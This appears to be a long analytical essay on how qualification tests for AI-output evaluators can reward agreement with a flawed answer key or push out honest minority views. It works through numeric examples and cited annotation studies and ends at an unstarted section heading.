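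Panels that agreed more were not generally better. One of Cooke's measures was how often a panel's central estimates were all too high or all too low. In panels where this happened more often, the experts' stated probabilities tended to be less reliable, but the panel's averaged estimates tended to have smaller percentage errors. None of these relationships was strong.

Cooke also compared experts within each panel, which is closer to what a qualification test does. Two experts counted as agreeing on a quantity if both their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. Across the 40 panels, the correlation between an expert's agreement with the rest and the reliability of that expert's probabilities averaged −0.08. Kurvers and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 between agreement and accuracy.

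But the average of −0.08 combines panels with strong positive correlations and panels with strong negative ones. Experts who agreed with the others tended to be more reliable in panels that were reliable as a whole, and less reliable in panels that were not. This is roughly what the factor (2p − 1) predicts. In a panel of overconfident experts, most ranges miss the true value, so the few experts whose ranges contain it disagree with most of the others. Cooke calls the result "hardly surprising", but adds that it will disappoint people who think scientific consensus confers credibility.

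### Where the findings conflict

Cooke's findings and those of Kurvers and colleagues are therefore consistent with the same formula, but the researchers disagree about how safely a tester can assume that the people setting the standard are usually right. Kurvers and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect in many, if not most, decisions between two options. Cooke's experts were vetted specialists answering questions in their own fields, yet in some panels agreement was a sign of poor judgement.

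The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Many people know enough to say which of two cities is larger, but to state a 90% range they must know how uncertain they are, and experts are often overconfident. AI evaluation includes both kinds of task. Most evaluators can recognise an openly threatening message, so agreement with a competent panel is good evidence of accuracy on that task. Finding a subtle mistake in a long technical answer is harder, and if a panel misses most such mistakes, ranking candidates by their agreement with it would place the best below the mediocre ones.

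Panel members' reputations are not enough to show that they are accurate. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts' opinions of each other were consistent, but the resulting rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. This does not contradict the results on mammograms or skin lesions, which concern agreement about cases rather than about who is an expert. But a developer who chooses incumbents by reputation has little assurance that they are right more than half the time on the hard items.

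When no correct answers are available, Kurvers and colleagues recommend choosing the people who agree most with others, while Weiss and Shanteau recommend choosing those who discriminate consistently. The arithmetic and golf results support using agreement for tasks on which people's errors scatter around the truth. The case for consistency is stronger when the whole group may share a bias, because Weiss and Shanteau's index does not penalise a candidate for disagreeing with the group about something it misses. A tester could sensibly use consistency to reject people whose labels are mostly noise, and use agreement to rank the rest only in categories where confirmed answers show that the current evaluators are usually right.

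## Can agreement tests pass on the experts' errors?

Suppose an expert panel has labelled 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and 85 of its labels are correct. Candidate A labels 95% of the responses correctly, and A's errors are independent of the panel's. Candidate B labels 85% correctly, and 12 of B's 15 errors are on responses that the panel also got wrong. An agreement test counts each of these shared errors as a match.

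| | True accuracy | Correct reference labels matched | Wrong reference labels matched | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 85 | 0 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Candidate A | 95% | 80.75 | 0.75 | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| Candidate B | 85% | 82 | 12 | 94% | 0.88 |

An 85% cutoff rejects A and admits B, although A makes a third as many mistakes. Someone who never made a mistake would score exactly 85% on average, and so would pass only a little more than half the time. (The kappas assume that half of the responses are unsafe and that errors fall evenly on both categories.)

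A disagrees with the panel on 18 or 19 responses and is right on 14 of them, but a tester who trusts the key will count them all as A's mistakes and see nothing odd in the results. B could easily make the same mistakes as the panel without cheating, by training on the same examples or learning the panel's habits from feedback in practice rounds.

### A ceiling and a reversal

A fallible key lowers good candidates' scores and can also put candidates in the wrong order. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, separate the two effects. They studied AI models that label text, but the algebra is the same for people. Suppose the reference is wrong on a share e of items, whichever label is correct. For yes-or-no labels,

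agreement = (1 − 2e) × accuracy + e + J

where J is the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce. In the example e is 0.15, so agreement is 0.7 × accuracy + 0.15 + J. For A, J is zero and agreement is 0.815. B would score 0.745 if B's errors were independent of the panel's, and the other 0.195 is J.

When J is zero, the reference still ranks candidates correctly on average, as Kurvers and colleagues showed, but no candidate can expect to score above the reference's accuracy. This ceiling can be surprisingly low when the score is a kappa. The table gives a perfect evaluator's kappa, assuming the reference is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items.

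| Accuracy of the reference | Kappa if half of items are unsafe | Kappa if 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.26 |

A cutoff of 0.75, like the one Hao and colleagues used, would exclude a perfect evaluator on balanced yes-or-no items if the reference were right less than 87.5% of the time. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that the applicants were poor evaluators.

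Lowering the pass mark lets good candidates pass despite the ceiling, but it can't correct a reversed ranking. At 80%, A would pass, but B would still score higher. If B's errors were independent of the panel's, B would share two or three of the panel's 15 by chance. B needs to share only six to overtake A, and eight to reach the 85% cutoff.

Longer tests make this problem worse because they measure agreement with the key, including its mistakes, more precisely. On a 31-question test with a pass mark of 27, A would pass by luck 30% of the time, and B would pass 96% of the time. On a 200-question test with a pass mark of 174, A's chance falls below 3% and B is almost certain to pass.

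Cheng and colleagues are fairly optimistic about J. They compare AI models or prompts against a fixed human reference, where they expect J to change little, and they found that it had minimal influence once kappa reached 0.5. That rule is less reassuring for human candidates, especially those the panel has trained. B has a kappa of 0.88 and outscores A, but would score below A without J.

Medical researchers have long known about both effects. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tend to err on the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of cases and the reference test detects 50%. If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test correctly appears to detect 80%. If their results among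 infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) showed that, in an extreme case, a classifier no more skilled than a coin toss could score fairly high against a flawed reference. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which resembles kappa.

### An answer key that copied one annotator

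*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) describes a real answer key that favoured one annotator over an equally good one. The researchers, who work at the data company Centific, examined the records of a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and tax numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked almost every text. A third person was supposed to settle their disagreements, but this did not always happen. When a disagreement was left unsettled, the software kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time, and none of the benchmark's documentation mentioned this.

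Experts later marked about a tenth of the texts again from scratch, and their labels differed from the key on 22% of those texts. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored both annotators against the key and against the experts' new labels using F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and false items.

| | Score against the key | Score against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.6 | 86.7 |
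| Second annotator | 88.8 | 86.8 |

A qualification test with a pass mark of 90 would have passed the first annotator and failed the second, even though the experts' labels show no difference between them. Copying is a cruder source of shared errors than common training, but it affects the scores in the same way.

"Error" may be too strong a word here. The annotators mostly agreed about what counted as personal information but disagreed about where it began and ended, such as whether "Dr" is part of a name. The experts' answers to such questions may be conventions too. The records don't identify individuals, so each "annotator" may have been several people.

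### When admitted candidates write the next key

Errors could outlast the people who first made them if successful candidates go on to write answer keys. Suppose everyone on the first panel resembles B. Of every 100 items, they all get the same 12 wrong, and each gets three others wrong at random. Each test has 200 new items, and three panel members set its key by majority vote. Half the applicants resemble A and half resemble B, and those who pass replace the panel. The table shows what share of the panel would then resemble A.

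| After round | Pass mark 85% | Pass mark 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1% |
| 2 | 35% | 1% |
| 3 | 38% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |

Majority voting removes most of the random mistakes but none of the 12 shared ones, because all three voters make them. The key is therefore right on about 88% of items, slightly more than any one of the voters. The panel's members agree with one another on 94% of items, which looks excellent by the usual measure. Candidates like B agree with the key on 97% of items, compared with 84% for candidates like A.

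At a pass mark of 85%, enough people like A get in by luck to weaken the error gradually, though nearly two thirds of the keys still contain it after five rounds. At 90%, almost none get in and the panel never changes. Raising the pass mark would look like raising standards, but here it protects the panel's mistakes. (It would protect a good panel just as well. If everyone on the first panel resembled A, the 90% mark would keep out nearly everyone like B.)

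The result also depends heavily on who applies. If nine in ten applicants resembled A, even with a 90% pass mark, about half the panel would resemble A after three rounds and about 90% after four. A shared error is most likely to persist when it is also common among applicants, perhaps because they all have the same professional training.

*Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2026) models a similar process in academic economics. Established researchers judge newcomers by how closely their work resembles the researchers' own, and the newcomers they accept judge the next generation. Men and women are equally productive and every referee treats them alike, but some research characteristics are slightly more common in one group. If men start out as the majority, the imbalance can persist indefinitely. When fitted to data, the model settled at about 20% women, and the women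 who got in were those whose work most resembled the men's.

They also found that mentoring narrows the gap but speeds up the loss of characteristics more common among women, because mentors teach newcomers to work as they do. Coaching annotators until they match the key could similarly let in more people like A, but only once they had learned to make the panel's mistakes.

Evidence from academic hiring supports the first step of this argument. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study that used AI to compare more than 40,000 abstracts. Committees were more likely to select candidates whose research resembled their own, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications.

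*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that annotation projects typically choose annotators for past accuracy and low disagreement with others. It also describes workers who give the answers they think the customer wants because they fear losing pay. Such workers could reproduce an expert panel's errors without believing them.

No published study seems to have followed an annotation project through several generations of evaluators to see whether errors persisted, so the long-run argument rests on arithmetic and analogies with other fields. A large vendor could probably test it with existing records, by asking independent experts to relabel old test items and checking whether later panels repeated the mistakes of earlier ones.

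### Do people share errors in preference labels?

This problem matters only if people make the same errors, which is hard to establish for preferences. A taste for long or neatly formatted answers is an error only if the labels are supposed to measure something else, such as accuracy.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem by comparing clinicians' preferences with their own ratings. More than 736 clinicians chose between pairs of AI answers to medical questions, without knowing which models had written them, and also rated each answer's accuracy and harmlessness. In a substantial fraction of the 26,804 comparisons, clinicians preferred an answer that they rated no safer than the other. Surface features explained slightly more of the variation in preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

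However, the surface features included clarity and completeness as well as length. A clear and complete answer is better for a patient, so part of this pattern isn't an error. Still, a safety test that used these preferences as its answer key would sometimes reward candidates for choosing the more dangerous answer.

The most preferred model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, which came second from last. (The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this comparison is only rough.)

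Formatting appears to influence people as well. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 human preferences from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time; for heavy jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures could be misleading if the structured answers also had better content.

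Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the content as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each pair. The results were much more favourable to human evaluators. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), people on average slightly preferred the answers with less of the feature, though they split about evenly on flattery.

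An even split can still produce errors if evaluators are supposed to mark flattery down. Chi and colleagues asked 94 members of the public to rate chatbot replies to people in distress. Replies written in the style of a friend endorsed the user's view of events more often than those in the style of a therapist, but people rated the two as about equally helpful. The raters' majority vote missed 40% of the endorsements that both experts had marked. A candidate who noticed those endorsements would be marked wrong under an answer key based on that vote. But many of the mistakes probably differed from rater to rater, since the raters hardly agreed with each other.

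There is less evidence about confident wording. Elhassan and colleagues suspect that it wins votes, but did not measure its effect separately.

Working conditions might also cause many people to err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this possible bias but does not measure it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares AI models, notes that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. If careless people all take the same shortcut, they will agree with one another, even though careless errors are usually thought to be scattered.

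Expert preferences can nevertheless track quality quite well. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal work that an AI model had produced at three intended levels of quality. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, and the combined rankings for each task had an average correlation of 0.91 with that order. Random errors largely cancelled out, which would not have happened if most of the lawyers had preferred the weaker work. But Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators can reach high agreement by relying on the same surface cues. In this experiment, the better versions may also have looked better.

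*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports interviews with annotation managers, most of whom calculated agreement between annotators and tried to make it high. Several acknowledged that high agreement did not necessarily mean the labels were correct.

### Shared errors in safety labels

Answer keys for safety labels differ considerably from what careful people decide, even though these labels should be easier to check because a written policy can settle many cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset of safe and harmful requests, and agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%, compared with 7.0% for others).

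We can't tell from this who was right, but the pattern for disguised prompts is a reason to suspect the answer key. The researchers think the disguises fooled the automated labellers that produced the original labels more than they fooled people. If so, candidates would lose points for seeing through a disguise and gain them for making the same mistake as the labellers.

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose developers checked by hand some of its apparent mistakes on five benchmarks. They attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong reference labels. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, so independent reviewers might have found fewer such cases.

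Some benchmarks now use AI models to write the key. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five models apply written safety rules to prompts and responses in 13 language settings, and kept an item only if at least four of the models agreed. This keeps one or two models' unusual mistakes out of the key, but an error that four models share stays in. People who checked a sample agreed with the key 81.6% of the time on average, almost exactly candidate A's score. That rate could mean that the key contains errors that people avoided, or that the key is nearly perfect and the people were careless.

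Models from different developers share some errors. Yue and Vance tested seven on news comments. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as human raters had, all seven were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with four or more words like "you" as one with none. A panel of these models would often agree on a wrong label. But Claude Haiku, which showed this bias on several forums, did not show it in conversations with chatbots.

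Asking people to correct a model's labels does not remove all such errors. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) compared a human-based key for sentence grammar with keys based on the output of two parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar. When the keys disagreed about a part of speech, judges who had not worked on the sentences preferred the human-based label 64% of the time over one parser-based key and 57% of the time over the other. Where the two parsers had agreed, the keys based on them were not clearly worse.

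*Bias in the Loop* found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected a model's mistakes. A panel that writes its answer key by correcting a model's draft may therefore favour candidates whose judgments resemble the model's.

### Auditing human labels with reward models

One way to look for errors in human preferences is to compare them with the scores of reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, using eight reward models and Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences about which of two responses is more helpful or harmless. For 7% of the pairs, none of the eight models matched the human label, and for another 19% only one to three did.

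The method is partly circular, because the reward models also learned from preference data. If those data contain the same errors as the labels under review, the models will confirm them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that the models may also exaggerate them. In the rewritten pairs, reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and the five surface features correlated, on average, about three times as strongly with the models' choices as with people's. An audit by such models would probably approve a label that wrongly favoured a tidy list and flag one that correctly favoured a plain paragraph.

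Yeh and colleagues also had three people review 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how many models had agreed with the original label. Where no model had agreed and the reviewers also rejected the label, 64% of the reasons they identified were plain mistakes. In one case, a user had mentioned board games as an idea for a date and asked for other suggestions, and the preferred response simply recommended board games.

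This kind of audit is therefore useful for finding careless labels. It gives much less assurance about the 37% of pairs on which all eight models agreed with the human label, because the models and the human could have made the same error.

### The case for matching the experts

Most people who fail an agreement test may still be less accurate than the panel. Suppose 100 people apply: 10 like A, 20 like B, and 70 careless people who are right 70% of the time and make independent errors. The careless people would agree with the panel on 64% of items. On a long test with an 85% cutoff, essentially only the 20 people like B would pass. Seven out of eight rejected applicants would be careless, and average accuracy would rise from 75.5% among all applicants to 85% among those admitted.

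A developer with no better test should use this one. The developer would lose its ten best applicants, but hiring everyone would be worse. Open calls may well attract a pool like this, judging by how many crowd workers failed Zhang and colleagues' attention check. The case for the test is weaker for invited specialists, who are less likely to be careless and more likely to have good reasons for disagreeing. A tester could also take a second look at people who narrowly fail, since A's 81.5% is far above the careless group's 64%.

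Another defence of the test is that the developer may want evaluators to apply a policy consistently, even if others would have written it differently. Cheng and colleagues recommend detailed common instructions for this reason when researchers need everyone to measure the same thing. If a company decides that its chatbot may discuss the dosage of common medicines, an evaluator who flags every such answer is doing the job badly, even if the objection is sensible. The 12 "errors" that B shares with the panel might be correct applications of the policy, in which case B is the better hire.

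Consistent labels are also easier to correct when the policy turns out to be mistaken. If every evaluator has treated a certain kind of response as safe, the developer can find those responses and relabel them all, without first working out who followed which rule, as they would have to if half of the evaluators had treated them as unsafe. But the developer would have noticed the problem much sooner if the evaluators had disagreed.

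This defence doesn't cover cases in which the panel misapplies its own policy. A panel may intend to flag dangerous medical advice and still overlook it when the answer is well written. If its members would change their labels once someone pointed out the danger, a candidate who flagged those answers was following the policy better than they were. (Some preference labels have no true answer at all, and then it may be wrong to call either side's label an error.)

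## What happens to honest disagreement over preference and safety labels?

When someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, one evaluator may prefer a reply that affirms the person's faith, and another may prefer a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) uses this example to show how two groups of users can want different things from the same model. Neither evaluator has overlooked a fact or misread an instruction, so a test that marks one of them wrong is not measuring skill.

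In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that researchers should resolve disagreements about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, but record disagreements about questions that people answer from their own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They add that people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too, so a tester can't assume that every unusual label is a considered opinion.

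### How a cutoff removes a consistent minority

A hypothetical test contains 100 chatbot responses. Careful readers all agree on the labels for 70 of them. The other 30 are jokes about religion, which 80% of people consider acceptable and 20% consider harmful, and nobody's view changes over time. The reference labels follow the majority. Careful candidates make random mistakes on 5% of items, and careless ones on 20%.

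| Candidate | Agreement with the reference | Same label when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 95% | 90.5% |
| Careful, minority view | 68% | 90.5% |
| Careless, majority view | 80% | 68% |

With a 75% cutoff, the careless candidate passes about 91% of the time, while the careful candidate with the minority view passes about 0.1% of the time. The careful candidate would have ranked higher if everyone had labeled the same items twice and been scored on consistency.

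Excluding the minority also makes the project look better. Apart from slips, two people picked at random before the test agree on 68% of the jokes and about 90% of all items, while any two people who remain after the exclusion agree on everything.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. If five people label each joke and the majority decides, keeping the minority in the pool would result in only about 6% of the jokes being labeled "harmful". But 67% of the jokes would draw an objection from at least one of the five. A developer who wants to know which responses offend a fifth of users needs those objections, and the test has removed everyone who would have made them.

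### The argument of *The Consensus Trap*

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues argue that annotation projects routinely mistake this kind of uniformity for quality. They write that a high Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha "requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels". Majority voting then overrides any remaining disagreement.

The example above partly supports this, since removing the minority does raise agreement. But "requires" is too strong, because in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines led one group to agree far more than the others. Munir and colleagues could reply that strict guidelines suppress divergent labels even when no annotators are removed. That objection is fair if the labels are supposed to record opinions, but not if the annotators have agreed to apply someone else's rule.

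The evidence cited for the claim is thin. One of the three works is about data literacy, and another is a dataset of how people relate the meanings of ambiguous words. In the third, a study of cross-replication reliability, Wong and colleagues object to fixed agreement thresholds but do not test what happens when a project removes the people who disagree.

Some of the review's other figures are also weaker support than they look. Munir and colleagues report that 42% of experiments exclude minorities by dropping small categories, but these minorities are people described in the datasets, not the people who label them. They also report that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that discussion among local experts can resolve it. Disagreement that discussion can resolve probably came at least partly from missing context rather than a lasting difference in values.

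Their best evidence comes from Jury Learning, a method that predicts how individual annotators would label a comment and lets a developer choose the make-up of the jury. Changing the jury's composition changed 14% of toxicity classifications. This suggests that the choice of labellers matters, at least for a substantial minority of items. The result doesn't measure how many people qualification tests turn away for holding an unpopular view.

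### How safety labels vary between groups

Researchers need many labels for each item to separate a group's shared view from one person's quirks. DICES-990 is one of the few safety datasets that has them. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India, balanced by gender and country, judged the last chatbot reply in 990 conversations that people had designed to provoke the model. Each question received 72 answers on average.

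*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed a range of safety datasets using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. The study estimates that datasets without enough cultural coverage could miss about 10% of unsafe items. These are presumably items that the missing groups would judge unsafe, so the figure measures disagreement rather than error.

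For images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the small panels that developers typically use. The researchers split their raters into a chosen group, such as South Asian raters, and everyone else. For each image and its prompt, they drew five ratings from each side, repeated this 100 times, and recorded the images that only one of the two panels would flag. Splitting raters by age made no large difference for explicit or violent images.

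Panels this small often disagree by chance, so a result like this needs to be compared with the disagreement between two panels drawn from the same group. If 30% of people in a group would flag an image, two random panels of five from that group will reach different majority decisions 27% of the time.

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked annotators to rate how harmful AI-generated images were to them and to others. The gap between the two scores was only about a third as large among Black annotators as among White annotators. The researchers could not tell whether the groups had different "others" in mind or had the same people in mind but made different assumptions about how sensitive they were. A safety test that has candidates judge whether an image is harmful, without specifying to whom, could therefore fail some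 of them for interpreting the question differently from the panel.

Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the labelling rules that distinguish demographic groups in DICES, but warns that these rules do not determine what any one person will value.

### When people disagree with themselves

Some of this disagreement may not reflect anybody's values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should find out whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.) They draw on decades of survey research. In a classic 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart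 often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

PRISM is a dataset in which about 1,500 people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in it where one person had scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The differences averaged 35 points and went as high as 90. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

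They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly reactions to greetings or plain facts. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like inattention, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

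These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They estimate the frequency in PRISM at 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in their main analysis, but at 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check. Some reversals may also be reasonable. PRISM participants scored several models' replies side by side, so a greeting could have lost points because a better one appeared next to it.

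A second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of how harmful Americans consider various requests to a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. Each person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

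People could reasonably disagree about whether the two reactor requests are equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. The first scored 15 points higher on average, which random answering would not produce. Many people may have thought the first sounded more like sabotage, but a 100-point difference between the two is still hard to defend.

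Evaluators also seem to have stable habits. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators made 4,200 comparisons of AI responses, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. A habit of choosing "neutral" may also reflect caution more than values. But showing an AI model an annotator's earlier judgements and explanations improved its predictions of that person's choices by up to 9.9 percentage points, which would be unlikely if the choices were mostly noise.

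### What the 18.6% figure measures

In their reanalysis of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the filter could not have been based on whether annotators changed their answers when asked the same question twice.

They measured inconsistency indirectly instead. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

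inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the person's scores

A low ratio means the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, but those prompts can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Someone who scores a request for warning signs of self-harm differently from a request for methods will look less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt 100. The ratio may therefore partly measure whether people judge a request by its topic or by its details.

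Filtering out inconsistent annotators also selects for strict ones. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. The same correlation would appear if lenient people drew finer distinctions, in which case the filter would remove their point of view as well as noise.

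The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers describe simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11% of them, while 17 and 11 together would be close to the headline figure. Since choosing the less consistent half also changed labels, removing noise can't explain all the changes. The researchers say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

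### Screening on comprehension and consistency

A tester can avoid penalising unpopular opinions by checking only whether candidates understand the task and give stable answers. Understanding is easy to test using items with undisputed answers, such as the 70 clear responses in the earlier example. Both careful candidates would match the reference on 95% of those.

To check stability, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of annotation. In the example, requiring the same label on at least 16 of 20 repeated items would pass 96% of careful candidates, whichever view they held, and 18% of careless ones.

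Literal repeats are a better test than the variance ratio, because they don't penalise people for drawing distinctions within a topic. The test should leave out greetings, since someone with no real preference between two greetings can still be a good judge of medical advice. It should include contested items, because an evaluator may be consistent on easy cases and erratic on difficult ones.

This kind of screening probably wouldn't exclude particular demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, politics and education explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure, although they had only 97 annotators and did not use literal repeats.

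Repeated items, like Weiss and Shanteau's index, cannot detect a candidate who consistently misreads the criterion, such as by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the project means "useful to this person". To detect this, the tester has to ask candidates what they think the criterion means, or include responses that are informative but useless. Repeated items also miss someone who flags everything, which the index does detect, though the clear items should catch that too.

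### Certifying people within groups

Certifiers can also compare candidates with people of a similar background, as the group-by-group version of the AltRA-Test does. This helps if views differ between groups but members of each group mostly agree. Suppose 60% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group consider the jokes about religion harmful. A single reference based on the overall majority would exclude 35% of candidates. A separate reference for each group would exclude 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 25% overall.

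That is an improvement, but it now mostly excludes members of the first group who don't mind the jokes, and who would have passed the original test. The project would enforce conformity within each group instead of across the whole population. It would also have to decide which group each person belongs to. Someone may be young, Indian, religious and a physician, and each of those groups could have a different majority view.

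The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests this is a serious problem. They asked nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all, to choose among replies written to express different values. These values were either traditional or secular, and either security-minded or self-expressive. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations, so a reference based on an Italian majority would misrepresent many Italians.

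Evaluators' backgrounds are more useful for recruitment than for scoring. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values* recommends setting recruitment targets for cultural region as well as age, gender and ethnicity. If no better indicator of region is available, it suggests using the country where someone has lived longest. A project can recruit a varied pool and still hold everyone to the same standard of comprehension and consistency.

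### Separating the policy from the opinion

For safety labels, a developer can ask evaluators separately whether a response breaks the written policy and whether they personally consider it harmful. Only the first question needs a reference label. If the policy permits jokes about religion that don't call for violence, a candidate who dislikes them can still label them "permitted", score 95% on the test, and record the objection under the second question.

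*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark with annotators in several Asian countries, does something similar. For each response to an image and a prompt, annotators first judge safety against a list of hazards, rating severity on a five-point scale, and then judge cultural appropriateness. The two judgments aren't fully separate, because annotators also judge safety within an assigned cultural context. Tamil, Hindi and Indian English have only four annotators each. If 20% of Tamil speakers hold a particular view, a random group of four will include nobody who holds it 41% of the time.

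Detailed policies have their own risk. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. The coders applied the definitions consistently, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

Developers can also ask evaluators for their own opinions, which can show when a policy may need changing. For example, most evaluators might mark a response as permitted but personally consider it harmful. An agreement score would not reveal this problem, because everyone would be applying the policy correctly.

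### Collecting opinions without an answer key

When a preference is a matter of taste, there may be no policy to apply. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released alongside their survey, contains such preferences, collected without requiring annotators to match a reference. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four responses and explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

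The project checked quality through training, attention tests and human audits of the explanations. An audit can spot a careless annotator without requiring a particular answer if the auditor checks only whether the explanation fits the chosen response. Judging whether the choice itself was good would turn the audit into another agreement test.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If a fifth of annotators hold a view, a random group of ten will include at least one person who holds it 89% of the time. That is enough to detect most substantial minorities, but not to measure their size precisely. The dataset also doesn't settle what developers should do with the disagreement. Training a model only on the most popular response would discard the minority's views as completely as excluding those annotators with a test.

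A varied group of annotators can reveal its differences only if the responses differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that, in 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four responses leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards security. They therefore instructed individual models to write several responses together that represented diverse values. On average across models, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

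The same is true of a qualification test for preference labels. If every response to the grieving user is secular, a religious candidate and a secular one may rank them identically and both pass with high marks. Their agreement would show that they judge secular replies alike, but not how each would choose between a secular reply and a religious one.

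## How can a qualification test detect errors in its own answer key?

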